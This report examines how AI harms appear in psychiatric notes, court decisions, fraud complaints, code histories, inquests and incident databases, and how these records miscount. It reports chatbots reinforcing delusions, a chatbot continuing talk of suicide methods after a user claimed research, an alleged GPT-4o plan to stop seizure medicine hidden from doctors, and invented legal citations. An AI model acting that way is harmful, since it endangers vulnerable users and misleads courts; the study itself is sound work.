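Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard published the Danish study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, as a preprint in November 2025 and in a psychiatric journal in 2026. It covered everyone who had at least one contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 1, 2022 and June 12, 2025. These 53,974 patients had 10,712,856 notes, about 200 each.

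Earlier studies used the same method to look for effects of the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine on psychiatric patients. Every patient lived through the pandemic, so the notes did not have to record who had been exposed to it. To detect harm from chatbots, the notes have to record both chatbot use and the harm.

The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each that ChatGPT suggested, such as "chatbox" and "ChatGBT". They left out the names of other chatbots because ChatGPT dominates the market and they had the impression that Danes use its name for chatbots in general. Two of the researchers then read every matching note independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

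They counted a patient as a case if chatbot use might have contributed to psychiatric symptoms. Their examples include a chatbot that reinforces a delusion or becomes the subject of one, a patient with an eating disorder who uses a chatbot to count calories, and a patient who asks a chatbot about suicide methods. This definition is broad, since a patient who asks about suicide methods may already have been suicidal and may have learned nothing from the answer.

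| Patients | Number | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any note with a search term | 126 (181 notes) | 0.23% |
| Possible harm | 38 | 0.07% |
| Seemingly constructive use, such as company or learning about an illness | 32 | 0.06% |
| Help with practical tasks | 20 | 0.04% |

At least 36 of the 126 patients are not in any of the last three rows. Among the 38 with possible harm, the main problem was delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The other 16 were in seven categories, including mania and compulsions, each with fewer than five patients.

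The 38 patients whose notes mention a possible harm are 0.07% of the 53,974, or about one in 1,400. Olsen and colleagues say the figures don't give an incidence, meaning the rate of new cases among people who use chatbots, because nobody asked the patients systematically. A patient was counted only if a clinician heard about the chatbot and wrote it down in one of 22 spellings. The 53,974 also include people who never used a chatbot, and probably some whose last clinical contact came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Olsen and colleagues also say the notes are not evidence that chatbots caused the harm, because nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

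Danish privacy rules kept the team from describing any of the 38 cases, so readers cannot judge how strict the two raters were. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) separately describes one case with the kind of detail that is missing. A man in his twenties with no history of mental illness used ChatGPT intensively for eight weeks, first for his master's thesis and then for personal matters. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full-time. Judging what the chatbot contributed depends heavily on the order of these events, which a table of 38 cases does not show.

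### Delusions about AI without a chatbot

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked only for psychosis. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee began the study after seeing more patients arrive with delusions related to AI. The team searched for AI-related keywords in 578,058 records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and read the notes to discard accidental matches. Two raters sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups, and a third rater broke ties.

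| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis": chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The middle group would produce false positives in an automated search. For example, one invented note reads "believes an AI is planting thoughts in his head", and another reads "says ChatGPT confirmed that his neighbours are spying on him". Both contain an AI term and a delusion, but only the second describes a person using a product. Software that counted every patient whose notes contained both as a case would have flagged 56 patients at Vanderbilt and been right about 28, a precision of 50%.

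People with psychosis have long had delusions about radio and television, but this doesn't show that either one made them ill. As AI becomes a bigger part of everyday life, more delusions will presumably feature it, even if chatbots harm no one. A search that doesn't separate patients whose delusions merely feature AI from patients harmed by chatbots would count that increase as a rise in harm.

The line between the first and middle groups also depends on what the clinician asked. A note about AI-planted thoughts may not mention a chatbot because the patient never used one, or because nobody brought it up. Some of the 28 in the middle group could therefore belong in the first. A better language model would not help, because these notes don't record whether the patient used a chatbot.

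Differences in what doctors record may also explain part of the study's main finding. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots, and one of them told Psychiatric News that such patients are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That is plausible, but doctors usually take the fullest history when someone first becomes psychotic, so they are more likely to learn about a chatbot then. A patient with a delusion about AI would end up in the first group if the doctor asked, and in the middle group if the doctor didn't. Remarks about recipes are more likely to turn up in the notes of patients the clinic has seen for years. Both patterns would produce a difference in the direction the study found, even if patients in the early phase were not especially vulnerable.

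The raters also sorted the 28 cases of "AI psychosis" by the role the chatbot played. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the object of the delusion in six, and triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. The remaining case fitted no category.

### Which service has more cases?

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
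| Text | 10,712,856 notes | 578,058 records |
| Search terms | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variants | AI-related keywords |
| Diagnosis required | None | Psychotic disorder |
| What counts as a case | Use that may have contributed to any psychiatric symptom | Use that worsened psychosis |
| Cases | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The Danish share is more than five times as high as Vanderbilt's, mostly because the two studies define cases differently. Vanderbilt's rules exclude patients who have an eating disorder but no psychosis. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions lowers the Danish share to 0.020%, about 1.6 times Vanderbilt's. With so few cases, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

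Dividing by the amount of text reverses the order, with 3.5 cases per million notes in Denmark and 48 per million records at Vanderbilt. A Vanderbilt "record" may not be equivalent to a Danish note, but the services clearly hold different amounts of text on each patient, about 200 notes in Denmark and fewer than three records at Vanderbilt. More text means more chances for a chatbot to be mentioned. Neither figure is suitable for comparing the two services, because neither accounts for how many people used a chatbot.

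The choice of search terms also affects which cases are found. The Vanderbilt preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples of its keywords, and reports that "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 54% of the 28 patients with AI psychosis. The other 13 matched on different keywords, so the Danish search would have found them only if their notes also contained the word "chatbot". But a short keyword like "AI" also produces false matches that somebody has to read, because doctors use the same letters for aortic insufficiency.

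Vanderbilt's raters agreed on 86.1% of their classifications. If that figure refers to the three-way sorting, about 35% agreement would be expected by chance, so the agreement score (0 for chance, 1 for perfect) would be roughly 0.8, which is unusually high for this subject. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinical raters read 185 accounts that people had sent to a support group for those harmed by chatbots, and they scored only 0.52 on whether an account described a delusion at all. The Vanderbilt raters did not have to make that judgment, because every patient they read about already had a diagnosis of psychosis. Agreement should be closer to 0.52 in a search that includes undiagnosed people, such as a search of family doctors' notes.

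Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with figures from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It is hard to see what this agreement could mean, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of weekly users and of messages. OpenAI's figures also include people who were psychotic for reasons unconnected with the chatbot. The exact match between the Danish 0.07% and OpenAI's share of weekly users is also a coincidence.

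### What keeps cases out of the notes

Surveys suggest that the notes miss nearly all chatbot use. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites two studies of adults with a present or past mental health condition. In the Dutch study, 38% of 771 adults had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints, and in the American study, 49% of 499 had used language models for mental health support. In the Danish data, 0.23% of patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot for any purpose.

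A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If 38% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot in this way, there were about 20,500 users, and the notes mention chatbots for at most 0.6% of them. Suppose first that clinicians wrote down every harmful case and left out only harmless use. The 38 cases would then be complete. Now suppose that they noted harmful use no more often than any other use. The 38 cases would stand for

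38 × 20,500 / 126 ≈ 6,200 patients,

or 11% of everyone the service saw. The truth is probably much nearer the low end. Doctors have more reason to write about a chatbot that feeds a delusion than about one that suggests recipes, and fewer people used chatbots in 2023 than when the surveys took place. But the notes alone cannot narrow the range.

The simplest reason chatbot use is missing from clinical notes is that clinicians don't ask about it. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of case reports, points out that patient assessments don't routinely cover AI use. Patients may not volunteer it either. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, describes patients who arrive with new ideas about themselves from a chatbot the clinician doesn't know about. The support group's forms illustrate the effect of not asking. The form for relatives and friends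 had no question about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and only 8 of the 90 people who filled it in mentioned one, compared with 52 of the 95 people who wrote about themselves. Some of that difference may be real, but much of it is probably due to the missing question.

Many clinicians hear about chatbot use. In a survey by the American Psychological Association, as many as 77% of American psychologists said that their patients use AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. But clinicians may not write it down, and a short mention is of little use to an investigator. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, gives "uses ChatGPT" as an example of a note with almost no useful information. Its better example records how many hours a day the patient uses the chatbot and for what, and whether it has changed any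 important beliefs or treatment decisions.

Patients often don't identify the product they used, even when asked directly. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. Of the 241 who had used a chatbot for their mental health, 62% named ChatGPT and more than a fifth did not name a product. Notes that doctors write from memory after an appointment are unlikely to identify the product more often.

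Coded data cannot fill these gaps. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) note in *An Echo Chamber of One* that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, so it has no code. Vanderbilt's 28 patients had seven diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and a psychosis attributed to drugs. The most common was unspecified psychosis, with eight patients. The Stanford hip study had billing codes to compare with its notes, and checking 300 complete charts could have shown how many revisions it missed. In the chatbot cases, the charts themselves are incomplete, so reading them more carefully would not help much.

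Asking patients about chatbots would help narrow the range for the true share of cases, which runs from 0.07% to 11%. Among a random 300 of the Danish patients, investigators would expect to find no cases, or perhaps one, at the low end of that range and about 34 at the high end. Some patients would deny or fail to recognise a problem, especially those with delusions, but even rough answers could rule out one end of the range.

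Au Yeung and colleagues want every psychiatric assessment to include a "technological history", much as it already covers alcohol and drugs. The clinician would ask which AI systems the patient uses and for how long, whether use at night disturbs sleep, whether the patient has named the chatbot or thinks it is conscious, and what happens when the patient stops using it. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* makes a similar suggestion. If clinicians recorded the answers in a fixed format, investigators could for the first time count users as well as harms, and compare patients who use chatbots with patients who said they don't. Searching notes for the word "chatbot" doesn't allow that comparison.

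### What adds cases that may not be real

In the Danish records, the number of notes that mention chatbots rose over time. In the Aarhus University press release *New research*, Østergaard says that part of the rise probably reflects greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He welcomes this awareness because it reveals hidden cases, but its effect on the count also makes the trend almost useless as a measure of harm.

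News coverage can change which harms clinicians look for as well as how often they look. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reports that news stories most often concern suicidal thoughts and behaviour. In the Danish notes, nearly twice as many patients had delusions as had suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If doctors learn about the problem from the news, they may ask suicidal patients about chatbots before they ask anyone else, which would shift the mix of harms in the notes towards the mix in the news.

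Labels can also affect patients. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people may come to interpret their own experiences through a term they first met online or in conversation with a chatbot. If a patient says he has AI psychosis, the doctor may simply write that phrase down, and a keyword search will then find the note regardless of what the chatbot did.

Studies of clinical notes can then become news themselves. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on media reports. Its entry for the Danish study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), classifies it as an event in which chatbot use had "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The entry omits the study's explicit caveat that it provided no evidence of cause. An analyst who treated the monitor and clinical notes as independent sources would count these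 38 patients twice.

### The wave that did not come

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he began reading about AI psychosis, but he says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that it never came. He is comfortable saying that AI is "very rare" as a catalyst, meaning that it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it. He also complains that people apply the label whenever AI is involved, which makes it harder to identify the patients for whom it may be accurate.

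Østergaard calls his 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could only find harms that somebody had written down. He considers chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness and fears the problem is more common than most people think.

Torous and Østergaard disagree less than they seem to, because they are mainly discussing different groups of people. Torous is mainly talking about people whom a chatbot made psychotic, though he thinks chatbots more often amplify or become part of an existing delusion. Østergaard's press release is mainly about patients who were already ill and got worse. Vanderbilt's figures of three catalysts and 18 amplifiers fit both accounts.

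They do differ on how much weight to give an absence of cases, and here Østergaard has the better argument. At the rate recorded at Vanderbilt, a psychiatrist with 500 patients would expect 0.06 cases in more than three years, and still fewer than one at ten times that rate. A psychosis specialist would expect more, but a problem that is fairly common across a country can still go unnoticed in a single clinic. Torous might therefore see few cases even if there were many, but this doesn't show that there are many.

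Clinicians' impressions also differ from place to place. The doctors at Vanderbilt thought they were seeing more such patients, and more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about their experiences with patients' chatbot use, most of them bad, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) reports. Clinicians who had noticed no problems had less reason to talk to a reporter.

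The London study may help. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a project by Hamilton Morrin, who also led the study of the 185 accounts. His team will first use anonymised records from the trust's mental health services to find out how often notes mention chatbots, which groups of patients use them and how. They will then read a selection of records from patients with psychosis, looking for signs that chatbots helped bring on their symptoms or made them worse. No results seem to have appeared yet.

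The first part would add a third service to compare with the other two. It would be especially useful if the team also ran the Danish and American search terms on the same notes, to show how much of the difference between the earlier studies comes from the choice of terms alone. The second part will face the same difficulty as the others. If the team compares patients whose notes mention a chatbot with patients whose notes don't, the second group will include many users who were never asked about chatbots, and any real difference between users and non-users will look smaller than it is.

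We can't estimate the missing rate from the 185 accounts, because they come from people who set out to report harm. But the accounts do suggest that a search of psychiatric notes could miss patients who don't recognise that they are ill. Morrin and colleagues found that this loss of insight appeared far more often in accounts by relatives and friends than in those by users, so whether such a patient's notes mention a chatbot may depend on whether a relative came to the appointment.

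### When AI drafts the notes

Many American doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the note for the doctor to correct and sign. Searches for chatbot harms will therefore increasingly run on text that AI drafted, whereas all these studies treat a note as something a clinician chose to write.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one such scribe made mistakes. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 doctors used it for 7,545 notes and checked 356 drafts for errors. The last column of the table shows how each type of error could affect a search for chatbot harm.

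| Error in the draft | Drafts affected | Possible effect on a search |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 64 (18.0%) | A patient's account of a chatbot disappears |
| Made up something nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | A chatbot appears that nobody mentioned |
| Wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation | 33 (9.3%) | A relative's chatbot use becomes the patient's |

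An error close to the third type already occurred in the pilot, when the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Doctors can correct such errors before signing, and most of the errors were minor. But of the 960 notes with data on editing, doctors left 14.9% exactly as the scribe had written them, though some of those drafts may have needed no changes. The pilot ran in 2024 with volunteers, none of them psychiatrists, so the rates for current scribes in a psychiatric clinic could be quite different.

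False mentions matter more when real ones are rare, and only one Danish note in 59,000 contained a search term. Suppose a scribe had drafted all 10.7 million notes with the error rate from the pilot, and one in 10,000 of the drafts with invented content included a false mention of a chatbot. If nobody corrected them, there would be about 120 false notes in addition to the 181 real ones.

Scribes may also add true mentions. The pilot counted an omission only if the doctor would have included the information, so leaving out a passing remark about ChatGPT that the doctor thought unimportant would not count. A scribe may well record that remark. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) provides some evidence that scribes make notes fuller in this way. It compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in two Massachusetts hospital systems,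 some written with an AI scribe, some with a human scribe and some with neither. The AI-drafted notes contained more psychiatric symptoms in all six areas studied. But the odds that the doctor made a new psychiatric diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or referred the patient were 17% lower at AI-scribed visits than at unscribed visits in the same period.

A language model, GPT-4o, rated the symptoms in those notes, so part of the increase could reflect how it rates text written by another model. Either way, an investigator who tracks symptoms in notes would see patients appear to get worse in the month a clinic adopted scribes. If the scribes also recorded more passing remarks about chatbots, the two increases would coincide and could easily look like cause and effect. If a clinic adds a line to each note saying that AI helped draft it, every such note will match a search for "AI".

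If the record system marks which notes a scribe drafted, investigators can deal with some of this by stripping out standard wording and comparing scribed with unscribed notes from the same months, as the Massachusetts study did. Scribes also produce a recording of what the patient said, which earlier studies never had. If a hospital kept the recordings from a random sample of appointments, with the patients' consent, investigators could count how often patients bring up a chatbot and how often the signed note includes it.

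## Court filings, complaints, software records and news as evidence of AI harm

Most harm from AI happens outside medicine, where no clinic records it. Some of it still appears in records that people keep for other purposes. Judges have to explain their decisions in writing, fraud victims file complaints to get their money back, and programmers keep a history of every change to their code. These records vary widely in whether they name the AI system and in how easily an outsider can confirm the harm.

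### Invented citations in court

Anyone can check whether a chatbot has invented a court decision, because real decisions are in the law reports. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

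Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has collected court decisions involving AI hallucinations since April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was suspected but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and had 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

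The entry for *Mata* lists ten invented citations, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The misrepresented cases are harder to confirm than the invented citations. Software can look up a citation, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that help people do so. But someone has to read a case to decide whether it supports the argument, and two lawyers may disagree about that.

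It is often unclear which AI system made the error, or whether one did. Of five entries in Charlotin's database from April to June 2023, the two concerning lawyers name ChatGPT, while the three concerning people representing themselves list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In one of these three cases, an Australian court said only that the man had perhaps had help from a program such as ChatGPT. None of the five entries gives the tool's version.

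A Nebraska case shows how an incident tracker can record suspected AI use as fact. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the state's supreme court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a commercial tracker still included the case among 48 documented AI incidents. Its entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved.

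A British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), is more explicit about such doubts. Lee warns that its 100 entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, that being listed doesn't prove AI was used, and that one judgment may account for more than one entry. People representing themselves make up 64% of the entries and lawyers 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. These shares don't show which group makes mistakes more often when using AI, since nobody knows how many filings each group writes with it.

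### Are fake citations becoming rarer?

Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models. That may be right, but cases can take months to reach the database, so the counts are weaker evidence of a decline than they appear.

An older copy of the database gives a rough idea of the delay in adding cases. Subtracting the last three quarterly figures from 2,334 leaves 1,406 cases up to the end of March. About half of the second quarter's 435 should fall before mid-May, which brings the total to roughly 1,630, but the database held only 1,455 on May 17. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin added about 175 of those cases later. Most were probably decided shortly before May 17, so the count of 117 for the latest eight weeks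 could still rise a lot. The third quarter's count may also grow, and the drop from 462 to 435 is small enough to be chance.

A falling count could also mean that errors have become harder to spot. A judge or an opposing lawyer is more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a small error in how a brief describes a real one.

To turn the count of fake citations into a rate, investigators need to know how many filings people write with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes an attempt to measure this in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined showed signs of AI drafting, up from almost none in 2022. If AI use is still rising while fake citations hold steady or fall, the risk per AI-assisted filing is falling.

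The estimate depends heavily on the settings of the software that detects AI text. With different settings, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints. To calibrate their method, the researchers used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing, reasoning that only AI could have made such bad mistakes. AI probably did write most of them, but *State v. Smith* shows that a fake citation doesn't prove it. Lawyers who check their citations may also rewrite more of the AI's prose, and a detector trained on the careless filings would tend to miss theirs. The researchers describe their estimates as conservative.

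### Complaints that blame AI

Consumers can complain about AI companies to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Its Consumer Sentinel database, which law enforcement agencies use to guide investigations, contained about 200 complaints against major AI companies when FedScoop obtained them through a public records request. Their subjects range from poor customer service to antisemitic remarks by chatbots. Officials removed the complainants' names, and FedScoop did not verify the claims.

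A complaint of this kind identifies the company, but the complainant also decides what went wrong and why. One of the released documents, in *Responsive Complaints* (2025), concerns ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link and that outsiders might then find. The complainant objects that users had to delete the links one by one, which an investigator could easily have checked. The complainant also argues that the links could expose sensitive work by government contractors and that OpenAI may have broken consumer law. The complainant does not report that any such exposure happened, and a court would have to decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

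Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes complaints from ChatGPT users about their mental health, obtained through a separate request to the FTC. Some may be the same complaints that FedScoop received, so the two sets can't simply be added together. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so a few hundred complaints can't be more than a tiny share of users' bad experiences, and there is no reason to think they are typical.

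The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center receives far more reports. Its report on 2025 was the first to give a separate count of complaints that mention AI. The table uses the figures given by PPC Land.

| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| All | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

The average loss is almost twice as high when a complaint mentions AI, but this doesn't show that AI makes fraud more costly. Victims of investment fraud tend to lose large sums with or without AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that this type of fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. That is 71% of them, compared with about 41% of losses overall.

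The FBI warns that the AI figures may be too low. Someone who falls for a well-written email usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. But the figures may also include fraud in which nobody used AI. A victim who has read about cloned voices may blame AI for a call from a skilled human impersonator. A fraudster may also promise profits from an AI trading program that doesn't exist, so the complaint mentions AI. The Vanderbilt study had the same problem with patients whose delusions were about AI.

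Bank records can confirm that a victim sent money, but they don't show how the fraudster wrote the message. Even a victim who correctly suspects the fraudster used AI rarely knows which product it was. Fraud complaints can help track a type of crime, but they are nearly useless for comparing AI systems.

Lawsuits usually contain much more detail. In October 2026, parents sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), they allege that GPT-4o made her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors. The complaint names the model, which clinical notes and fraud reports usually do not. It is still one side's account, written to win a case. A court may later test it against the conversations and the medical evidence,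 but if the parties settle first, the public may see only the allegation.

### Code that an AI tool has signed

Programmers usually keep their code in Git, which saves each change as a "commit" with its author, date and a short message. Some AI coding tools add their name to the message as co-author or commit changes under their own email address. So the record sometimes identifies the tool automatically, which almost never happens with a chatbot.

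Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* uses these marks to find security flaws that AI tools introduced. The name comes from "vibe coding", or having AI write software from instructions in plain language. The tracker starts from public advisories, notices that describe a flaw and often link to the fix.

For example, an advisory might warn that any visitor to a photo-sharing site can delete other people's pictures. The tracker finds the commit that fixed the flaw, then looks up the earlier commit that last touched the lines the fix changed. It checks that earlier commit for marks left by any of 40 AI tools. If it finds one, a language model reads the fix to work out what was wrong, then judges whether the earlier commit caused the problem.

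Tracing can go wrong because the last person to change a line may only have changed its spacing. If the fix adds a missing permission check without altering any old line, there may be no obvious line to trace. A mark also shows only that an AI tool took part in a commit, so a human may have written the faulty part. Vibe Security Radar acknowledges that tracing sometimes picks the wrong commit and that the language model may misjudge borderline cases.

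Between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, the tracker found 78 flaws linked to AI tools, 43 of them rated high or critical. It scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace only the 24% that came with a fix. The 78 flaws are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 traceable advisories, but even that figure is not an estimate of AI's share. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, said that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound because the other flaws were not necessarily written by humans.

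Zhao's example is OpenClaw, a program that seems to have been written largely with AI. It has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confidently link only about 20 of them to an AI tool because most traces of AI are gone from the program's history. If AI wrote nearly all of the faulty code, the tracker caught about one in 15 of the flaws AI introduced.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists 6 new AI-linked flaws for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. Some of this rise may come from security researchers taking an interest in one popular program, OpenClaw, which accounts for 20 of the 74 flaws found by March 20 and five of the ten most recent entries on the tracker's front page.

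Eight of those ten entries name Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the other two name Devin. Claude Code may appear more often because more people use it or because it marks its work more reliably than other tools do, so the count doesn't show that it writes worse code. A company whose tool leaves no mark will appear to have no problems, much like a device manufacturer that never files reports.

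A security flaw is also not yet a harm, since someone may fix it before anyone exploits it. It is closer to a malfunction in MAUDE. Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that the flaws lead to breaches, but the tracker counts only the flaws.

Public code histories provide a denominator more easily than the other sources discussed here, because they also include the changes that caused no trouble. Investigators could count all the commits that an AI tool signed, calculate the number of flaws per thousand, and compare that rate with the rate for unsigned commits from the same project. The comparison would understate any difference, because the unsigned commits would also include plenty of AI-written code.

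### Inquests and access to the conversation

A coroner in England and Wales who finds circumstances that create a risk of future deaths must report them to whoever could act. The recipient has 56 days to reply, and the Chief Coroner publishes most of these reports, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Chapter 16* says the circumstances need not have contributed to the death under investigation. A coroner could therefore raise a concern about a chatbot without deciding that it played any part. The reports would be useful as early warnings, but counting them would not show how many deaths chatbots caused.

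No published report appears to name a chatbot so far, but at least one inquest has discussed one. The Guardian (2026) reported in March on the death of someone who had asked ChatGPT about methods of suicide. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, noted that ChatGPT's replies had expressed some concern, but that it had continued the conversation after the user said the questions were for research. Wilkinson was worried about the effect of AI but felt unable to act because of its growing scope. A search of only the published reports would probably miss this case.

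Coroners can question witnesses and demand evidence, so their findings are much stronger evidence than a complainant's account. But they may not be able to get online records. *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025) reports on the suicide of a 16-year-old who had used a web forum where people discussed suicide methods. No chatbot was involved. Gritt, the coroner, tried to obtain the boy's online activity from Google through Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and received nothing. As he understood it, Google's position was that its American parent company held the data and that US law prevented it from complying.

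The police could examine the boy's activity only because his parents could supply his likely usernames and passwords. Gritt found that the forum had probably reinforced the boy's decision and so contributed to his death. He wrote that without the passwords, the investigation would have been incomplete on a matter of grave concern. Most large chatbot companies are also American and could take the same position as Google.

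### When one study becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor collect cases from all areas of life, mainly through published articles. Their entries usually name a product, because a well-known name helps make a story newsworthy. The journalist may have checked the harm carefully or repeated an allegation from a lawsuit.

The AI Incident Database separates incidents from reports, which are the articles and statements about them. Incident 1192 concerns a 16-year-old who "allegedly" received guidance on suicide from ChatGPT. One of the reports filed under it, number 6892, is OpenAI's own statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). These numbers suggest that the database holds about six reports per incident. Counting reports instead of incidents would give a total several times too high and would inflate the most famous cases the most.

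Grouping articles is harder when they report on a study. The OECD monitor logged press coverage of the Danish search of psychiatric notes as a single incident, although the study had found 38 patients with possible harm over almost three years. That count is far below the number of patients, but it still overstates the number of new events, because a publication is not an event in which AI harmed someone. The entry also refers to lawsuits, which may have their own entries.

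The same 38 patients can appear in a preprint, a journal article, a press release, dozens of news stories and the OECD's entry, all based on the same 181 notes. The OECD page labels both its summary of the case and its reasons for calling it an incident as AI-generated, which may explain why the entry leaves out the study's caveat about cause. The tracker that listed *State v. Smith* made a similar mistake when it put a case in a category that its source did not support.

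Removing duplicates requires recognising the same person or event in two sources. For lawsuits and court decisions, names and case numbers are usually enough. But the FTC's complaints are anonymous, and the Danish study describes none of its 38 patients, so nobody outside the hospital could tell if one of them had also spoken to a newspaper.

Capture-recapture, the method applied to the hip revisions, won't work here either, because two databases that draw on the same newspapers will overlap heavily even if both miss almost every case.

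### Which records name the system, and which can be checked

| Source | Does it name the AI system? | Can an outsider confirm the harm without trusting the reporter? |
|---|---|---|
| Court decisions on fake citations | Sometimes the product, rarely the version | The error, yes; that AI made it, often not |
| Complaints to the FTC | The company, often the product | Usually not |
| Fraud complaints to the FBI | Rarely | The payment, often; the use of AI, rarely |
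| Lawsuits | Yes, sometimes with the version | Only if the evidence comes out |
| Security flaws in public code | Yes, if the tool signed its work | The flaw, yes; any damage from it, no |
| Inquests | If the coroner can get the conversations | Largely, since the coroner investigates independently |
| News-based databases | Usually | Depends on the original source |

Court filings and public code are the best sources for the second question because they contain the AI's output. A reader can look up an invented case or examine a faulty line of code years later. With fraud and self-harm, the output is usually in a private message or account, and the public record contains only someone's description of it.

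Court filings and software records also cover work that other people have reason to check. Opposing lawyers look for weak citations, and security researchers look for flaws in popular software. Nobody has a similar reason to read a person's conversations with a chatbot, so success in tracking fake citations and faulty code doesn't mean the same approach would work for delusions or bad medical advice.

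## Identifying the AI system, its version and its users

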